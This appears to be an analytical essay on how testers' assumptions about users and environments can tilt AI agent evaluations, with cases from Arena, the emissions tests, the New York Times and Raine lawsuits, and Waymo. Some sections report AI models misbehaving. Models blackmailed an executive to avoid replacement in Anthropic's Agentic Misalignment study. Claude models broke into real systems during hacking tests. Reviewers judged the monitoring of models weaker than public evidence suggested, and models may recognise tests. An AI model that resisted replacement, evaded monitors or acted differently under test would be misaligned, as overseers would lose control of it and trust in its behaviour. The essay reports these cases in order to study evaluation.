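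These results describe what happens when tools fail, and a shop also needs to know how often they do. Suppose a share s of its tasks run into silent faults like the ones Hu and colleagues used, and that Claude Opus 4.6 does as well on the shop's tasks as on theirs. Its overall success rate in percent would be:

71.5 × (1 − s) + 53.9 × s = 71.5 − 17.6s

If 1% of tasks have such faults, the rate falls only to 71.3%. If half do, it falls to 62.7%. The shop could estimate s for timeouts from its server logs. Silent faults are harder to count because they leave no error message, so the shop would have to compare a sample of the tools' answers with the underlying records.

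ReliabilityBench puts faults on a separate scale, so a tester can see how quickly an agent gets worse as faults increase. The shop still needs its own records to know where it falls on that scale.

Testing only the setting that looks harshest is risky too, because the hardest setting differs between agents. Hu and colleagues call silent faults the most difficult condition, and average scores were lowest there, by one point. But five of the nine agents, including GPT-5.2, did worst with a mixture of clear and silent faults. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 7.6 points with the mixture and 17.6 with silent faults alone, so testing it only with the mixture would miss the larger drop.

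## How can the party that sets the environment model tilt the result?

A company selling an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 could truthfully publish the 7.6-point drop with mixed faults and leave out the 17.6-point drop with silent faults alone. Another company might publish the same figure in good faith, having tested only the mixture because it looked harsher. A reader who saw only the published figure couldn't tell which company meant to mislead.

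### Five ways to tilt a test

None of these requires a false number, and only training on the simulator changes the system under test.

| What the tester does | How it can happen innocently | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an easy simulated user | The team uses the language model it already pays for | The agent succeeds 77.8% of the time instead of 63.6% |
| Leaves out a group or a condition | Some people are hard to recruit, and some tools are hard to simulate | The agent succeeds 50.6% of the time instead of 45.0% |
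| Runs several set-ups and reports the best | Engineers adjust the test until it seems to work properly | An agent with a true success rate of 70% scores about 73% |
| Trains the agent on the simulator used in the test | The team has only one simulator | The agent learns that customers volunteer their order numbers |
| Calls an awkward failure unrepresentative | The simulator really did make a mistake | The refund agent's failure rate falls from 5% to about 1% |

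The first row compares the easiest AI model playing the customer with real people. The second covers a hypothetical case in which half of the customers speak African American Vernacular English and the tester recruits none of them.

The result in the third row is due entirely to chance. If each test of the 70% agent has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the best of seven results will average about 73%, which is 1.35 standard errors too high. The best of 27 will average about 75%, or about two standard errors too high. If some set-ups are also easier than others, the best result will be higher still.

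In the last row, the shop reads through its failures and decides that customers who mix up two orders aren't typical. Those customers accounted for 4% of conversations in its first estimate. Without them, one conversation in 96 fails.

Excluding a failure can be right, for example when the simulator has invented hospital rooms that the task doesn't include. But simulators also produce false successes, as when a refund agent passes only because the simulated customer volunteered everything. A tester who looks for simulator faults only among the failures will make the agent look better than it is, even if every exclusion is justified.

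### A simulated user with a favorite

Several research groups have published checks that testers can use to assess a simulated user's quality before relying on it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the checks by deliberately introducing faults into simulated users. In the most worrying case, they instructed the simulated user to favor one agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. The user's goal, requirements and writing style stayed the same, and the other agents faced the ordinary simulated user.

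The researchers started from records of real people working with agents on things like web apps, games and design files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each record into a profile of the user's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, once normally and once with a fault. A good check should give the faulty version a lower score.

They adapted four earlier sets of checks (SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together and Sim2Real) to this kind of work and tried ten faults on them. Sim2Real uses the behavioral part of the User-Sim Index, the 0-to-100 score from the study with 451 participants.

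| Fault in the simulated user | Earlier sets that noticed it |
|---|---|
| Favors one agent | None |
| Stays annoyed because the real user was annoyed with a different agent | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approves broken work | SimulatorArena |
| Stops too early | SWE-Together |
| States every requirement at the start | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Pursues a different goal | VISTA |
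| Forgets the user's requirements | SWE-Together |
| Writes in a different style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Helps the agent fix its own mistakes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Switches to another language | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, VISTA caught five and Sim2Real caught none. A tester who ran all four would have caught every fault except the favoritism, which shifted the agents' scores and ranks. The new checks that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose caught all ten.

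The earlier sets of measures mostly test whether a simulated user writes like a real person and sticks to the right goal, and a biased user can do both. One measure in the new set compares how often simulated and real users report a bug, ask for a change or tell the agent to carry on. By that measure, the groups with biased users were closer to real people than the unbiased groups in about 87% of comparisons. Human raters who saw a normal and a biased conversation side by side picked out the biased one 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

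Some quality checks give lenient simulated users higher scores. On all three of VISTA's measures, groups of users that approved broken work outscored normal users in at least 99% of comparisons. A developer could therefore choose the highest-scoring simulated user in good faith and end up with one that accepts almost anything.

### How good is the check that caught it?

The new set detects favoritism by ranking the agents according to the simulated users' reactions and comparing that ranking with a trusted one. It uses Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agree, where 1 means they are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Favoritism lowered tau by 0.04 on average. That is a small change, but nine agents form 36 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes tau by only about 0.06, so one company can gain a place while tau hardly changes.

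SimulatorArena nearly caught the favoritism too. Its ranking agreement fell by 0.03, but the margin of error just reached zero, so this counted as a miss. The researchers also used the new check as a filter, with a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the fully biased sets of conversations. It kept 98% of the unbiased sets, while the best earlier measure kept 10%. But when only a tenth of the sampled conversations were biased, the new check was barely better than guessing, so a small amount of favoritism would probably still get through.

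The perfect score should also be discounted somewhat. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed the faults around the same three levels that their checks measure. A set of checks also gets credit if any one of its measures reacts, which favors sets with many measures. Sim2Real scored zero partly because a catch required its index to fall in at least 97.5% of comparisons, and it fell in 91% when the writing style changed. All eight researchers list an affiliation with Arena, which ranks AI models by the votes of real users and so would benefit if people distrusted simulated ones. None of this weakens the finding that four existing sets of checks missed a biased user.

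In practice, the check also needs a trustworthy ranking to compare with. When the researchers compared six simulated users, they derived the ranking from about 1,000 real sessions per agent. A developer may have that many sessions, but most outside testers don't, so they can't run the only check that caught the favoritism.

The same comparison shows how much freedom a tester has without cheating. The simulated user with the best overall quality score put 10 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order (a tau of 0.44). The one with the best ranking agreement got six pairs wrong. A company could choose whichever one ranked its own agent higher, and it could defend either choice.

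Bias can also arise without anyone asking for it. In one case, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both image files, while another delivered only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

In another case, a real user asked for accurate speech software that runs on an ordinary processor, and the agent suggested two programs. The profile listed those programs as the user's requirements. A new agent that chose equally good alternatives might get complaints. If the records come from a developer's own agent, the profiles could carry that agent's habits into tests of its competitors.

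### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Arena's main leaderboard, long known as Chatbot Arena, doesn't use simulated users. Anyone can type a request, compare replies from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Companies can't choose easy users, but they can still learn from the users they see and decide which results to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons from Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. The comparisons covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper found that Arena let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made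 clearer that its high-ranking Llama 4 entry was customized to please voters, and announced changes to the leaderboard's rules.

The large companies also received more data, because a provider sees the requests and votes involving its own models. Based on the number of comparisons, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%.

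To measure how much the data help, the researchers trained an AI model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests that also came from Arena's users. The share of comparisons it won rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. This is good evidence that training on data from a test's own environment can raise a score substantially, though it doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the live leaderboard. Some of the gain may also be real improvement, because a model that learns what Arena's users ask for should be more useful to anyone with similar requests.

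Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. They also submitted private versions to measure the benefit.

Arena disputed the study within days. It said the paper contained factual errors and that any company was welcome to submit more versions. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for versions the public couldn't use. The reply reasonably answers the charge of favoritism, provided smaller companies knew about the offer. It doesn't address inflated scores, which would become more common if every company tested 27 versions.

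How inflated the scores are depends on why the winning version won. If it was the best of 27 different models, its high score is deserved. If it was lucky, new votes after the release will gradually bring the score down. But if the company kept the version that best suited the tastes of Arena's visitors, more votes from the same visitors won't correct the score.

### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

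Carmakers in Europe didn't choose the conditions of their carbon dioxide test, but their results still drifted away from real-world emissions. Until 2017, regulators took the official figure for each new type of car from a laboratory cycle in which the car covered about 11 kilometers in 20 minutes and accelerated slowly, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. The laboratory was warm and the air conditioning was off.

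The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared cars' official emissions figures from laboratory tests with fuel records from ordinary driving. Cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 39% more in 2017.

The gap between official and real-world emissions grew over the period. Official emissions from new cars fell by about 30%, but real-world emissions fell by only about 10%. If the test had merely been unrealistic, the gap would have stayed roughly constant, and buyers and regulators could have allowed for it. Part of the growth had innocent causes, such as the spread of air conditioning and of plug-in hybrids that their owners seldom plugged in. But carmakers also learned to use the leeway in the rules. They could measure a car's rolling and air resistance with specially prepared tires and tape over the gaps in the bodywork,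 and they could declare a figure up to 4% below the measured one.

The carbon dioxide gap didn't require the kind of cheating Volkswagen admitted in 2015, when about 11 million diesel cars were found to contain software that recognized a laboratory test and cut pollution only then. Each step was small and many were legal, which makes the gap the closer parallel for most AI testing. The gap also suggests that taking the environment model away from the developer isn't enough if the developer can keep adapting to a test that never changes.

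Online platforms may soon have similar incentives, as British and European regulators start to use safety scores as evidence of compliance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, show mathematically that a platform can improve its safety score without reducing the harmful material users see. Their examples are synthetic, so the paper doesn't show that any platform does this.

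### The case for letting the developer choose

An outsider who sets the environment model can also get it wrong, and usually knows less than an insider. A shop, for example, knows how often its payment system times out and what its customers complain about. It also has a strong motive to find double refunds before release, because it pays for every one.

That motive is weaker when someone else bears the loss. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop keeps the money and might never record the case as a failure, because a customer who gives up looks much like a satisfied one.

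The developer has far more data than outsiders do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The environment model was wrong, because Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, which no outsider could have done without access to those records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

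But Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search, which covered about 141,000 records, because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic itself found those tests later, while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Supporters of the developer can also point out that deployment eventually shows whether its assumptions were right. OpenAI published even the bad forecasts from its deployment simulation, such as the one for calculator hacking. A developer that runs such a check and reports its errors deserves more trust than one that publishes only a benchmark score. Still, OpenAI ran the check on its own private records, so nobody else could have exposed the error if OpenAI had not reported it.

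### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

The argument from better data assumes that what the developer knows reaches the people who rely on its conclusions. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are a good test of that assumption.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misalignment, meaning AI models acting on aims the company didn't intend, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Part of the argument addresses situations that tests may have missed, claiming that expected harm is low even from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and that Anthropic hasn't discovered. The report lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

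METR reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained examples withheld from the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

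The examples didn't overturn the main conclusion, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of the monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. But the examples made the reviewers' view less favorable to Anthropic. Without them, a member of the public who read the report carefully would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic also deserves credit for not vetoing the review or redacting parts of it, though it could have done either. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. But Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked from the internal report alone, so they couldn't have found a problem that Anthropic had left out of that report too.

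Outside review had already affected an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version.

METR then got much broader access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

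When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't provide the redacted information. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of an ordinary test result get less information, because companies rarely list the set-ups they tried and dropped.

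## Does a failure count if ordinary users would rarely cause it?

A tester may be right to drop a failure as unrepresentative, depending on whether failures count because they are frequent, because they are harmful, or because somebody could cause them. Each view has serious supporters.

### Three ways to count

People who run large services tend to weigh failures by how often they occur. They argue that every system fails on some input, so a list of possible failures never ends and engineers can't use it to decide what to fix first. Musa's advice to test operations in proportion to their use is based on the same idea.

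Safety engineers and courts more often count by expected harm, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand turned this into a rule for negligence. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss, the owner should take the precaution when:

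B < P × L

Security researchers count any failure an attacker can cause. An attacker searches for an input that works rather than picking inputs at random, then repeats it and perhaps tells others, so a failure that has never happened can become common within a week. Some people extend this standard to failures that an unlucky user could cause by accident.

Suppose the online shop has these estimates for its refund agent:

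| Failure | Cases per million conversations | Loss per case | Expected loss per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong delivery date | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Refunds twice | 500 | $40 | $20,000 |
| Reveals a customer's address to someone she is hiding from | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pays out on a forged note | 0 so far | $400 | $0 |

The wrong date ranks first by frequency and the leaked address by expected harm. The forged note would cost the shop $400,000 if a gang used it a thousand times, but only the attacker's standard gives the shop a reason to fix that failure. Expected harm looks like the best compromise, though it requires the shop to put a dollar value on every failure. If the shop valued the harm from the leaked address at $20,000, the leak would rank no higher than the double refunds.

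Rarity alone doesn't settle whether a failure counts, because a rare failure can still happen often in a widely used system. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million replies would have happened about 2,500 times a day. Someone who gets 20 replies a day would have a 0.7% chance of seeing it within a year. Severity also matters, since nobody would delay a release over a misplaced comma, even one that appeared 2,500 times a day.

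### The New York Times and "normal people"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced several paragraphs of its journalism. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) argued that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." It said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such "highly anomalous results".

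The Times called OpenAI's hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI's motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024). The newspaper said it had prompted GPT-4 with the opening words or sentences of its articles, and had needed to do so only because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Both sides used the same examples, but the Times wanted to show what the model had memorized, which doesn't depend on how many people would write such a prompt, while OpenAI was describing ordinary use.

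In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York considered the examples when deciding whether the publishers had plausibly alleged that users were infringing copyright. The defendants relied on an older case in which a legal publisher could name nobody who had copied its work except its own lawyer. Stein found the Times's position stronger than that publisher's because the Times had more than 100 pages of examples and also alleged widely publicized cases involving users. "Plausible" is a low bar at this stage of a lawsuit. The judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they give reason to expect supporting evidence.

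The Times has since dropped its claim that OpenAI contributed to users' infringement, but for another reason. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), it did so after the Supreme Court set a demanding standard of intent in a different case. The Times still claims that OpenAI itself infringed copyright.

The argument about normal use has meanwhile acquired numbers. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, describes four kinds of test:

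| Test | Size | What ChatGPT or the underlying models reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Search of real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | Over 68,000 replies | Nothing |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts about 19 works | Over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Adversarial tests by some of the publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works |

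OpenAI says its own adversarial prompts used techniques "no ordinary user would conceive of". The publishers' experts also used unreleased AI models and settings that ChatGPT users don't have. When these experts extracted something, they got less than 4.4% of the work on average.

According to OpenAI, verbatim copying in real conversations was rare no matter who measured it. OpenAI's own expert found it in 0.00012% of the sample, which is 1.2 per million conversations, or 1,200 per billion. OpenAI puts the rates from the publishers' experts between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The zero in the second row adds little, since 68,000 replies would contain 0.08 cases on average at the rate OpenAI's expert found.

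The publishers dispute both the claim that copying was rare and the sample itself. In July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that ChatGPT's records show, or would have shown if properly produced, "substantial and systematic" reproduction of their work. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, including ones that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They also say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the sampled conversations, which left too few in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* presents the company's resistance to the newspaper's demands for conversations as a defense of users' privacy.

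If the allegations are right, the missing conversations could matter a great deal, because people who ask ChatGPT for a newspaper article may be the ones who prefer not to save their conversations. The date of a conversation also matters. In March, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A rate measured with the filter in place is weak evidence of what users could get without it.

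OpenAI's figures are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT regularly reproduces old articles, provided the sample is sound. They are much weaker evidence about whether training on the articles was lawful. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue in their October brief that copying whole articles for training was not fair use, the legal exception OpenAI relies on, and that damages should run per article. On that view, the number of users who later see a passage doesn't change how many articles OpenAI copied. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion.

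The rates matter more to a separate part of the fair-use test, which concerns whether ChatGPT harms the market for the articles. The court had not ruled on fair use as of November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### Misuse as a defense in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in.

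In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also said that its terms require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. OpenAI's answer only listed its defenses, and no court had ruled on them when it was filed.

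Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, the manufacturer has to show that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Showing that it was rare isn't enough. This makes it awkward for OpenAI to cite its terms as evidence, because a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it. The terms may still help OpenAI on other points, such as how much responsibility it shares. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept of foreseeable misuse.

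OpenAI's own figures also suggest that such conversations are foreseeable. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained some sign of suicidal thoughts.

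Suppose a chatbot responds dangerously to 1% of those messages and to no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.0005%, or five per million messages, which would look excellent in a summary. But a person in crisis would get a dangerous response to one message in a hundred, and would rarely send only one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a test made of single messages would probably have understated the danger.

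In a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the narrower argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That could be true even if OpenAI expected some users to plan violence. A duty to warn may depend on recognizing the individual, but a tester needs to foresee only the kind of user.

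### Waymo's good average and closed freeways

A regulator has acted on rare failures by a driving system with a very good average safety record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reports both the analysis and the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

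Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its count of injury crashes. But an average over all roads could hide a much higher crash rate at closures, just as the refund agent's overall success rate could hide its failures with a rare dialect.

A software fault also differs from a human mistake because the whole fleet can share it. A lane closure that confuses one Waymo may well confuse the others, whereas one driver misreading a set of cones doesn't make the next driver more likely to do so. Triggering the fault takes no skill or malice, since road crews close lanes every night.

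California's restriction covered only freeways, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. That seems a sensible use of both kinds of evidence, since the low average supports letting the cars operate and the incidents support keeping them off the roads where they failed. Waymo went further than the restriction and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

### Were Anthropic's blackmail scenarios too contrived?

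In the Times case, critics of the test said the prompts were unnatural. Critics of *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, said its whole scenario was unnatural. The researchers gave each AI model control of email at a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

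The first objection to the study is that many conditions had to hold at once. The model had a secret, a deadline, the means to use the secret and few other options. Lynch said publicly that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The paper acknowledges that putting so many important facts close together may have made the models more likely to use them, and reports that Anthropic had seen no such behavior in real use.

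*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on scheming by AI models more broadly. It compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It recommends proper control conditions and less use of language that assumes human motives.

Lynch and colleagues answer part of this objection in the study. Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, and a scenario developed on Claude also worked on models from other companies. In a control where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, the blackmail disappeared. They argue that developers should look for such behavior while it is still easy to fix, before agents get wide access to private information.

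Both sides have a point, because the 96% is a failure rate within one scenario. Estimating the probability of failure in real use also requires knowing the share of tasks in which an agent meets that scenario. If that share were one in ten million, a billion tasks would produce about 96 blackmail attempts. The study doesn't estimate the share, so its results can't predict how often blackmail will happen. But they do show that an AI model can fail this way without being instructed to cause harm.

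The models may have behaved badly because the scenario looked like fiction. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first classify the scenario as real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it classified the scenario as real and in 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious test, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's stated belief may not drive its behavior. A better check would be to remove the contrived details one at a time, for instance by placing the emails about the affair among thousands of routine ones, and measure how quickly the blackmail rate falls.

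### Making the search look for plausible failures

Instead of arguing about plausibility afterwards, a tester can build it into the search. Two early attempts did this in different ways.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to simulate the responses of an agent's tools. One version of the simulator was designed to create situations in which a careless agent would do damage. People checked whether the simulated tools had behaved as real tools could, and whether the agent's action was dangerous. They judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be valid. The researchers also tried to reproduce seven severe failures from a simulated command line on a real one, and succeeded with six.

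The human check established that a failure could happen, but not how often it would. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of ToolEmu's cases, but that rate depends on the 144 risky cases in the test. The agents of 2023 are long obsolete, but researchers still use the approach. Hu and colleagues have a language model simulate the tools, and their trouble with invented hospital rooms shows why somebody still has to check the simulation. OpenAI's replays of coding tasks also give the simulator records of what the real tools returned.

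*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) brought adaptive stress testing to language models. One AI model learned to write messages that drew toxic replies from another, and it earned a higher reward if the messages were also likely text. Earlier automated attacks often produced strings of words that nobody would type. The researchers measured likelihood by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict. For a message of N words, where Pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the words before it:

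Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log Pᵢ)

If the model gave every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. (In practice, models count word fragments rather than words.)

The method's weakness is its reliance on a language model for the assumed distribution of user messages. ASTPrompter scored messages with the same model it was attacking, and its first experiments used versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. A fluent insult can have low perplexity even though few customers would write it, while "it never came, sort it out" followed by two typos could have high perplexity even though shops receive such messages every day. The method therefore removes gibberish more reliably than it finds messages people actually type.

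Later work dealt with the two halves of the problem separately. Deployment simulation takes its messages from real users, so it doesn't need a language model to estimate which ones are likely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, addresses scale. The researchers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful reply, measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts, and extend the trend to as many as a thousand times more prompts than they tested. A developer could use this to estimate whether a failure missing from a small test will appear after release. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones, so a forecast based only on polite, complete requests may not hold for other kinds.

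## How can a result be made less dependent on one party's assumptions?

Every test depends on assumptions about users, but a company can report its results so that readers can substitute their own, or it can let someone else make some of the assumptions.

### Failure rates for each group

The easiest remedy is to publish a separate failure rate for each kind of user. Of the two assistants compared earlier, A fails 1% of the time with users who give full information and 20% with users who don't. B's rates are 4% and 8%. A shop that expects between 5% and 40% of its customers to leave something out can calculate that A would fail between 1.95% and 8.6% of the time, and B between 4.2% and 5.6%. The shop then knows that B is the safer choice if it has guessed wrong about its customers, though this doesn't settle which assistant is better.

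To measure the rates precisely, the tester should include a larger share of difficult users than real use would bring. If 5% of 1,000 conversations involve difficult users, A's 20% rate is based on only 50 conversations and has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. If half the conversations involve difficult users, the standard error falls below 2 points. The larger share doesn't distort the final result because readers weight the rates by the real shares.

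Testing every combination of traits quickly requires many conversations. Four traits with three values each give 81 combinations, so 100 conversations for each would take 8,100. But leaving out combinations is risky. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examined predictions of the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and found that errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Separate breakdowns by age and by race can hide this pattern.

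A group's rate also needs the right denominator, because an agent that gives up before sending an email can't leak a password in it and may look safe. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, graded each task on 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria and left out any safety criterion whose risky step never happened. They also tracked how often they did this, so that readers could tell a careful agent from one that never faced the risk.

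Group rates still depend on how closely a group's simulated members behave like real ones, and a group that nobody thought of has no rate.

### An upper limit for uncertain shares

A reader who can't estimate the shares may still be able to say how wrong the tester's could be. Let r(x) be a situation's real probability, while p(x) and f(x) keep their earlier meanings (its assumed probability and whether the system fails in it). If no situation is more than k times as common in reality as the tester assumed, then:

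Real failure rate = Σ r(x) f(x) ≤ k × Σ p(x) f(x) = k × measured failure rate

With a measured rate of 0.1% and k = 5, the real rate is at most 0.5%.

This limit doesn't hold if the test gave some real situation a probability of zero, because no multiple of zero reaches the real probability. The test also provides no evidence about what happens in that situation, so the system might fail every time. The only way to limit the overall failure rate is to limit how common the untested situations are, and that figure has to come from somewhere other than the test. If forged notes make up at most 5% of real conversations and the test had none, the shop has to add the whole 5%, for a limit of 5.5%.

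The simple limit is often too pessimistic. Suppose 20% of the test users leave something out, both assistants fail 4.8% of the time, and k = 2. The limit is then 9.6% for both assistants, but reaching it would require every failing conversation to be twice as common in reality as in the test. If only the mix of users can change, at most 40% leave something out, so A fails at most 8.6% of the time and B at most 5.6%.

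Distributionally robust evaluation does this kind of calculation for many traits at once. The tester chooses which traits may shift and looks for the mix of users with the worst average result. An early version, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), lets the tester hold part of the distribution fixed. For example, a shop could assume that customers will keep asking about the same products but may word their requests differently.

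Li and colleagues calculate the worst average over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the test data, where α plays the role of 1/k. For assistant A and α = 50%, the worst half of the users contains the 20% who leave something out and another 30% who don't:

(20% × 20% + 30% × 1%) / 50% = 8.6%

The choice of α is another assumption that one party can use to skew the result. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest group that must get good results, which gave 5% in the warfarin data. Alternatively, the tester can fix the highest acceptable failure rate and report the smallest α that meets it. If a shop accepts a failure rate of up to 10%, A is good enough for any subpopulation that includes at least 42% of the test users, and B is good enough for any subpopulation. Li and colleagues also used the method to choose between AI models before deployment, with CLIP,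 which matches images to text, as their example.

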